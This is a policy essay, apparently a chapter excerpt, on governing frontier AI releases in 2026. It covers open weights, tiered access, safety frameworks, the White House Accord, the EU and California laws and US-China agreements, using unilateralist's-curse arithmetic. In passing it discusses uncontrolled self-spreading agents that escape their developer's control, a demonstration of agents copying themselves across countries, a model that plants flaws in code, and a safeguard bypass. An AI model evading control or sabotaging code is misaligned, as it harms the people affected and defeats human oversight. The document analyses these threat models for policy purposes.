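Critics accept that a delay is possible but object to its drawbacks, one of which is that the time can be wasted. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that restrictions take money and attention away from repairing the systems that make AI attacks dangerous. While Washington was tightening its control of Mythos, the administration proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's budget. Closed rivals and open models will catch up in any case, and a country that spent the delay on access rules will be no better defended when they do.

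AI companies also give very few defenders access. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but only about 200 organizations had them after the June expansion. The rest had to wait, including many small ones that no company would think to invite. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes a new center of power, in which AI companies help decide which defenders get the strongest tools. A security firm that isn't admitted may lose customers to one that is.

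Control over access is also useful for purposes other than safety. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it told users when it switched them to a weaker model for questions about cybersecurity or biology, but not when it did so because it had concluded they were trying to copy the model's abilities. Researchers protested, and the company apologized and made the switch visible two days later. On June 12 the White House put Fable and Mythos under export controls that covered all foreign nationals, after Amazon reported a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't easily comply, so it withdrew both models from everyone. They were available again by October. The Stimson Center notes that the order followed a public quarrel between the government and Anthropic over military use of its models, so people had reason to wonder whether safety was the only motive. A foreign hospital or ministry that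 relies on such a model can lose it overnight because of a dispute it has no part in.

Withholding weights also hampers research. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that outsiders need the weights to find hidden faults, such as a model that plants flaws in the code it writes, and that people who know a field can adapt a model to it better than the model's developer can. By August 2025, outsiders had published over 160,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen and 140,000 of Meta's Llama. If the best models are always closed, everyone will have to rent them from a few firms and accept those firms' assurances about privacy and safety, which the article calls "digital feudalism". Restrictions also hinder defenders, as Hugging Face found when a commercial model's safeguards blocked its investigation of the July break-in.

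The article also argues that there should be confident evidence of harm before anyone restricts a general-purpose technology. Banks can block suspicious payments and sellers of synthetic DNA can screen orders, so a developer's refusal to publish is not the only protection. Commey adds that controlled access protects a company's subscription revenue whether or not it makes anybody safer, so a company may restrict a model more than is good for society. He also warns that a company may publish weights to undercut a competitor while other people bear the harm from misuse.

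The demand for confident evidence is the weakest part of this case. AI Frontiers wrote in 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages". Eight months later, Anthropic had a model that it considered too dangerous to release to the public. Waiting for proof makes sense only for decisions that a developer can reverse. The Stimson Center concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, the first model of its kind.

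The objection about power is much harder to answer, because openness empowers the same people who could launch an agent. A developer that reduces M to prevent a launch also reduces the number of outsiders who can check its claims, compete with it or defend themselves without its permission. Better safeguards don't remove this conflict. The right choice depends on how bad one successful launch would be. If the worst outcome is a wave of fraud, a few companies' control over a basic technology is probably the greater harm. If one agent could help start a pandemic, a period of concentrated control is easier to justify, as long as someone other than the developer decides when it ends.

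### Opening models by degrees

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel propose a middle position, in which developers open a model only as far as they can show it to be safe. Developers would still publish most models. If a model crosses a danger threshold but has clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download it, much as medical databases such as the UK Biobank admit approved users. Others could experiment with it in an isolated sandbox without obtaining the weights. Public bodies such as the AI safety institutes would work with experts on biology, chemistry and critical infrastructure to set the thresholds and document the tests.

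A verified download gives each approved researcher a copy of the weights that they could leak, so the unilateralist's curse returns among the recipients. If each has an independent 1% chance of leaking the weights, through carelessness or on principle, the chance that at least one does is 18% with 20 recipients and 87% with 200. In a sandbox, the weights stay with the developer, who can shut out a user who abuses the access. That makes the sandbox the better choice for the most dangerous models, although researchers can't study a model's internals as freely.

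Tiers also answer part of the objection about power. If a public institute sets the thresholds, a company can't keep a model closed merely because that is profitable, and a university knows what it has to do to get access. Commey wants developers to end a defender-first window when defenders reach concrete milestones, such as tested patches for the most important software, rather than on a fixed date. He also wants developers to state in advance what would reopen a release decision, such as a comparable foreign model or a failure to deliver the promised fixes. Both rules would make it harder to extend a temporary restriction indefinitely.

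Özcan and colleagues admit that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier of their scheme, which would leave most of the world without access to those models. They think that might still be the safest course, especially if governments and scientists agreed on it. AI Frontiers would instead presume that a model can be open, but it accepts independent tests before release and a written justification for the decision. The two positions are similar on procedure but differ on what should happen when the tests are inconclusive, as they often will be for a new ability.

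Verified access and sandboxes cost money to run, and a developer that skips them gets its model to users sooner. If four of the five developers in the opening example adopted tiered access and kept their most dangerous weights private, but the fifth continued to publish at its old rate of 0.5 a year, the average wait for a release would be two years.

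## Agreements and laws that would have to bind the least cautious

A developer can publish a dangerous model even if its rivals have promised not to, so many people want governments to make restraint compulsory. Bostrom and colleagues warn that where no international law applies, deferring to national laws "would merely create a new unilateralist situation between nations". The nation with the most favorable view of the initiative is the most likely to allow it.

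The value of any pledge, accord or law depends on whether it covers the least cautious actor able to release a model or launch an agent, and on what happens if that actor remains outside it.

### The curse between nations

Suppose 100 developers could each publish a model with V* = −2. If each decides alone, the chance that at least one publishes is 90%. If they instead work in five countries and obey national regulators who judge no better than a single developer, the chance that at least one regulator approves publication is 10.9%, and a developer in that country still has to want to publish. If each regulator averages the estimates of four independent experts, the chance of approval falls to about one in 6,000.

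National laws would therefore help a great deal if governments differed only in their errors, but they also differ in their national interests, which act like the personal term in the earlier model. A country that expects to gain 2 for itself from a release with V* = −2 will allow it half the time, however many experts it consults.

A simple game shows how one such country affects the others. Suppose that when a developer publishes a model, its country gains 1 in customers and influence, and every country loses 4 because the weights cross borders. If a developer then releases a second, equally capable model, its country also gains 1, but the release adds no harm because everyone already has the first model.

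| | B forbids publication | B allows publication |
|---|---|---|
| A forbids publication | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −4, B: −3 |
| A allows publication | A: −3, B: −4 | A: −3, B: −3 |

Country A does best to forbid publication if it expects country B to forbid it, and to allow publication if it expects B to allow it, since A then at least collects the gain. Both countries can forbid publication without either making a sacrifice, but each needs to be confident that the other will. But if B puts the harm to itself at only 0.5, B does better by allowing publication whatever A does, and A's best reply is to allow it too.

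The second release does add harm if A's model is better than B's. A country with the leading developers therefore has a reason to keep its best models private even when others publish weaker ones.

Both governments' behavior in 2026 resembles the bottom right corner of the table. China has been courting other countries with open-source AI, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). In the United States, the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* argues that Chinese models have become the global default for open weights and that American companies should respond by publishing more of their own.

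### What companies have promised

Voluntary restraint has worked in science before. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. Bostrom and colleagues report that the moratorium held until the Asilomar Conference of February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. But the pause lasted less than a year and the scientists gave up little income by waiting, whereas AI companies would be giving up sales for an unknown period.

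Most leading AI companies have instead written their own safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. Özcan and colleagues found in 2025 that these frameworks differed widely. Mistral had published a framework for moderating what users type but none for testing what its models could do. Meta had a fuller framework but published the weights of its most advanced models without publicly assessing them against it. Outsiders cannot check whether a company follows its own framework, and a company without one can publish a model's weights without breaking any commitment.

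Even a strict framework can change. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped this commitment, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The waiting-time arithmetic somewhat supports the change, because a company that holds back alone gains the world very little time. But companies are most tempted to skip precautions in a close race, which is when the commitment no longer applies. If every company adopts the same condition, no company in a close race will pause. The change concerned development, and Anthropic still keeps its weights private.

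In a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, coordinate the pace of development, and support cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever others did. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it, and Elon Musk endorsed the proposal, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. By November OpenAI had what Zvi, in *AI #195*, calls "somewhat embedded evaluators". An evaluator inside OpenAI can warn about OpenAI's models, but only the second and third steps could restrain a company that doesn't want evaluators.

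The broadest American commitment so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. The one-page document calls for internal controls on dangerous abilities, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. President Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign.

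None of these four layers forbids a company from publishing a model's weights, although an auditor or a board committee might object to a particular release. The accord also misses the developers most likely to publish a powerful model, since none of the six companies whose open models came closest to the frontier signed it. All the signatories except Anthropic have published weights, but several of them keep their best models closed.

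The accord neither names a common auditor nor sets a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. This could bring the curse back in a different form. Suppose a model's safeguards fall short by 1, and each auditor's error has a standard deviation of 1. Any one auditor will approve the model 15.9% of the time. A company that can ask five independent auditors and keep the most favorable report will get approval 57.8% of the time. A company acting in good faith won't do this, but the accord is supposed to restrain less careful ones. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which could close this gap.

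### The American tests that leave out open models

An executive order in June 2026 set up an American government testing program. Companies can voluntarily submit their most advanced models, and officials can get access to them in the 30 days before release, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026).

On August 4 the White House told companies that it wanted only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities in its testing program, according to people familiar with the meeting. American open-weight models are exempt, though officials may review one later if its abilities improve sharply. Chinese open-weight models are also exempt, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The program therefore covers only models that their developers could withdraw, since nobody could recall an open-weight model after its release.

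There is a reasonable case for testing only closed models, because open models trail them by several months. Officials who find a dangerous ability in a closed model are also warned about what the public will soon be able to download. But the warning is useful only if somebody acts on it, and the program gives officials no power over the open model. The program also gives developers a small incentive to publish their weights, since doing so lets them avoid a review.

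National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross defended the light-touch approach, arguing that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be "obsolete 48 hours after" it was finished. He is right that a list of named models would soon be out of date, but a rule about abilities, such as being able to guide a novice through making a pathogen, would last longer because the danger doesn't depend on which model has the ability.

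The administration has kept the details of its AI framework private. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller AI companies were unhappy about this. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of organizations asked the White House to publish the framework, arguing that Congress needs to see it while it works on its own AI rules. Secrecy also prevents developers in other countries from adopting the same tests.

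### What the laws cover

The European Union has the broadest law, the AI Act, which applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. It exempts open-weight models under free licenses from some paperwork, but not if they pose "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks it could cause across the Union, and report serious incidents, whether or not it publishes the weights.

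Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These powers are a threat to Mistral, which is French, and to any foreign company with European customers, but a developer with no European business has little reason to fear them. A recall can't retrieve weights that people have already downloaded, so the law works only if the prospect of a fine makes developers careful before release.

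The European Union's Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the law. Özcan and colleagues explain that open models are hard to monitor after release, so for these models the code puts more weight on safeguards before release, documentation and warnings to the people who will build on them.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, report on each new model before deploying it, and tell the state about serious incidents. The heavier duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law allows a company to publish the weights of a dangerous model as long as it makes the required disclosures. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on published safety plans and incident reports.

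These state laws may not last. The White House has proposed a national policy framework that would override state AI laws and create no new regulator, according to a machine-written summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). It was still a proposal in July. Democrats have since won both chambers of Congress, so the administration will probably have to bargain over any such law.

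China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues note that they focus more on content control, intellectual property and users' rights than on testing for unexpected abilities. The measures govern services offered to the public inside China, so they are mostly not intended to cover Chinese companies that publish weights for people abroad to download. Four of the six leading open-weight developers are Chinese.

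| Measure | Publishing weights | Launching an uncontrolled agent |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | no ban | signatories should stop their own models from breaking into systems |
| American testing program | open models exempt | not covered |
| EU AI Act | allowed after risk assessment and mitigation | duties on developers; personal use largely exempt |
| California's act | allowed with disclosure | developers must assess the risk that a model escapes control |
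| China's 2023 measures | no specific limit | no specific rule |

The AI Act and California's law apply more clearly to developers than to individuals who launch agents. The AI Act places most of its duties on developers and on organizations that use AI in their work. People who use AI for purely personal purposes are exempt from the duties of users, and this exemption might cover someone who launches an agent at home out of curiosity. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades the control of its developer or user, but someone who launches an autonomous agent gives up control on purpose, and the law regulates the company that trained the model.

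Ordinary criminal law covers part of this gap. Breaking into computers and committing fraud are crimes whether a person does them directly or uses an agent. But prosecutors might have trouble proving that the launcher intended a particular break-in, and they would usually act only after the harm. A law against knowingly running an agent without any means of stopping it would let them act earlier. It would deter some reckless people and give hosting companies clear grounds to close an account, but it would do little about a malicious launcher who expects to stay hidden.

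### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Since most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, an agreement with China could cover many of the actors that American and European rules miss. The two governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026. They then agreed to set up a safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026) and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

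A safety channel would be most useful after a launch. An agent's copies can reach several countries within hours, as in Palisade's demonstration, and no single government could shut them all down. Officials who can reach each other quickly have a better chance of finding them. In the earlier formula, this lowers the chance that a launched agent succeeds but does not change the number of people able to launch one.

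Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should be launched without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese state news agency gave a broader account, quoting Xi as wanting the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

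As Bessent described it, the agreement restrains governments that might launch military agents. This is useful because armed forces have both the money and a motive to give agents more autonomy. But neither account mentions inspections, private launchers or the publication of weights. Xi's wording could be a starting point for talks on these issues, although the Shenzhen meeting produced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

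Unlike the other measures, American export controls can affect developers who have agreed to nothing. A Chinese company can ignore the White House Accord, but it cannot easily train a leading model without advanced chips. On November 16 the Commerce Department tightened its rules on Chinese companies that rent such chips in data centers abroad. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls have to work at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

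Chip controls slow developers down but don't change what they do with a finished model. Some chips also get past the controls. In July an American official accused Moonshot, which publishes the weights of its Kimi models, of illegally acquiring advanced Nvidia chips. The United States is also seeking the Chinese government's cooperation, and the controls make an agreement harder to reach. China has threatened countermeasures. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* also doubt that Trump can still deliver what he promises Beijing after his party's losses in Congress.

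### What an agreement could contain

The least restrictive agreement would be a shared threshold. Developers or governments would name a few abilities, such as helping a novice make a pathogen or spreading across ordinary servers on its own, and nobody would publish the weights of a model that has them. Most open models would be unaffected, so even companies that favor openness might accept it. Anthropic and Nvidia, which disagree about much else, both oppose blanket bans on open weights, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

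A threshold is only as reliable as the tests that show whether a model has crossed it. Suppose five developers each have a model that is over the threshold by 1, and their tests have errors with a standard deviation of 1. If each developer tests its own model, the chance that at least one finds its model under the threshold is 57.8%, the same as in the original curse. The developers have agreed on the rule, but the most favorable test result still decides whether a model is released. People also get more out of a model after its release, so the threshold would have to be some distance below the level of ability that is dangerous.

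Joint testing before release would address the first problem. If one body tests all five models and they are similar enough to share a single verdict, the chance of a wrong approval falls to 15.9%, or to 2.3% if the body averages four independent tests. But the body would need the power to delay a release. The British and American institutes that jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026 could not stop Moonshot from publishing it.

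Governments would be reluctant to let a rival examine their companies' best models, which may have military uses. The tests are sensitive too, because anyone who reads a good set of questions about making pathogens can learn which steps matter. Governments could instead agree on what to test for, run the tests at home, and let foreign observers see the procedure and the scores.

Competing companies that agree not to sell or publish something may also break antitrust law. The leading American laboratories have asked Congress for an exemption so that they can cooperate on security threats, including the theft of their models. The Manhattan Institute proposes granting it on the condition that the laboratories publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once those models pass independent risk evaluations. This would increase the number of releases but require each model to be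 evaluated first. The new models might draw ordinary users away from less secure ones, but someone launching an agent maliciously could still choose the model with the weakest safeguards.

A licensing law would go further than a pledge because it would also bind domestic developers who never wanted to join. A government could forbid anyone to publish weights above the threshold without permission, and could fine or prosecute those who did. But a developer might move abroad or publish through a foreign subsidiary. Licensing also gives officials power that they could use to protect favored companies or punish critics, and the 2026 export order against Anthropic's models makes this worry plausible.

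Agreements between countries need some way to detect cheating. A ban on publishing model weights is unusually easy to monitor in one respect, because anyone can see when a company publishes them. But by then it is too late to prevent the harm, so the ban depends on deterrence. If a country gains 1 unit of benefit from publishing and is sure to be punished, a penalty slightly above 1 unit is enough to deter it. If it could instead leak the weights anonymously, with a one in five chance of being traced, the penalty would have to exceed 5 units.

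Leaks can also be genuine, which makes punishment harder to justify. In 2023 Meta gave selected researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and a copy was on the open internet about a week later. Governments would have to agree on how companies store their weights and when they publish them. Checking storage would mean admitting inspectors to data centers, which is much more intrusive than watching download sites.

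### How many would have to agree

The pessimistic case is that only a worldwide agreement would work, and that governments won't reach one in time. If a single country allows publication, people everywhere can download the weights from there. With 195 countries that each judge a release with V* = −2 as well as one careful developer would, the chance that at least one allows it is about 99%. International agreements take years, while open models trail closed ones by months. The Paris summit of February 2025, the last large international meeting that Özcan and colleagues discuss, produced a declaration that endorsed open-source AI but set no rules on when a model is too dangerous to release openly. Its 64 signatories did not include the United States or Britain.

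Requiring everyone's consent would also create spoilers. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a Norse myth in which the goddess of the underworld will release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. One giantess refuses, and he stays dead. Similarly, a treaty that takes effect only when every country has ratified it lets any one country block it.

The optimistic case is that only a few countries need to agree, because few have developers able to train such a model. The companies closest to the frontier, open and closed, are in the United States, China and France. If three governments judge the release independently, the chance that at least one allows it falls from 99% to about 7%. A country without such a developer would not add to the number of releases, whatever its laws, unless a developer moved there. Training a leading model still takes hundreds of millions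 of dollars and a large supply of advanced chips, so a move would be hard to hide.

The optimists are right about the first release of a new ability, the release that matters most when the weights can't be recalled. An agreement among three governments would also be easier to negotiate than one among 195, and each would know whom to blame. But a small group can still contain the least cautious actor. If one of the three values the influence it gains from open models more than it fears the harm, the 7% no longer applies. The optimistic case therefore depends heavily on Amodei's hope that China has its own reasons to fear biological weapons. Sharing the results of dangerous-capability tests with Beijing might change its estimate of the harm more than a general appeal for caution would.

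The small number is also temporary. Two students estimated the cost of copying the full-size GPT-2 at about $50,000 in 2019, and in 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reproduced it for about $672, a 74-fold fall in five years. (The $20 model mentioned earlier matched only the smallest GPT-2.) At the same rate, a model that costs $300 million to train today would cost about $4 million in 2031. GPT-2 was tiny by current standards and may be an extreme example, but even if costs fell much more slowly, thousands of organizations could eventually afford to train such models.

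By then, an agreement among a few governments would no longer control who has the ability. Governments could try to control its use, but they would have to find files that fit on an ordinary disk and agents running on private machines. Decades of copyright enforcement have not stopped people from sharing films. Bostrom described a "high-tech panopticon", in which the authorities monitor everyone all the time, as a way to stop every person who would use a widely available technology to destroy civilization. Few people would accept that while the danger was still hypothetical. A threshold agreement would at least postpone the choice between such surveillance and the danger, and its value depends on whether defenders use the delay to make a single launch less dangerous.
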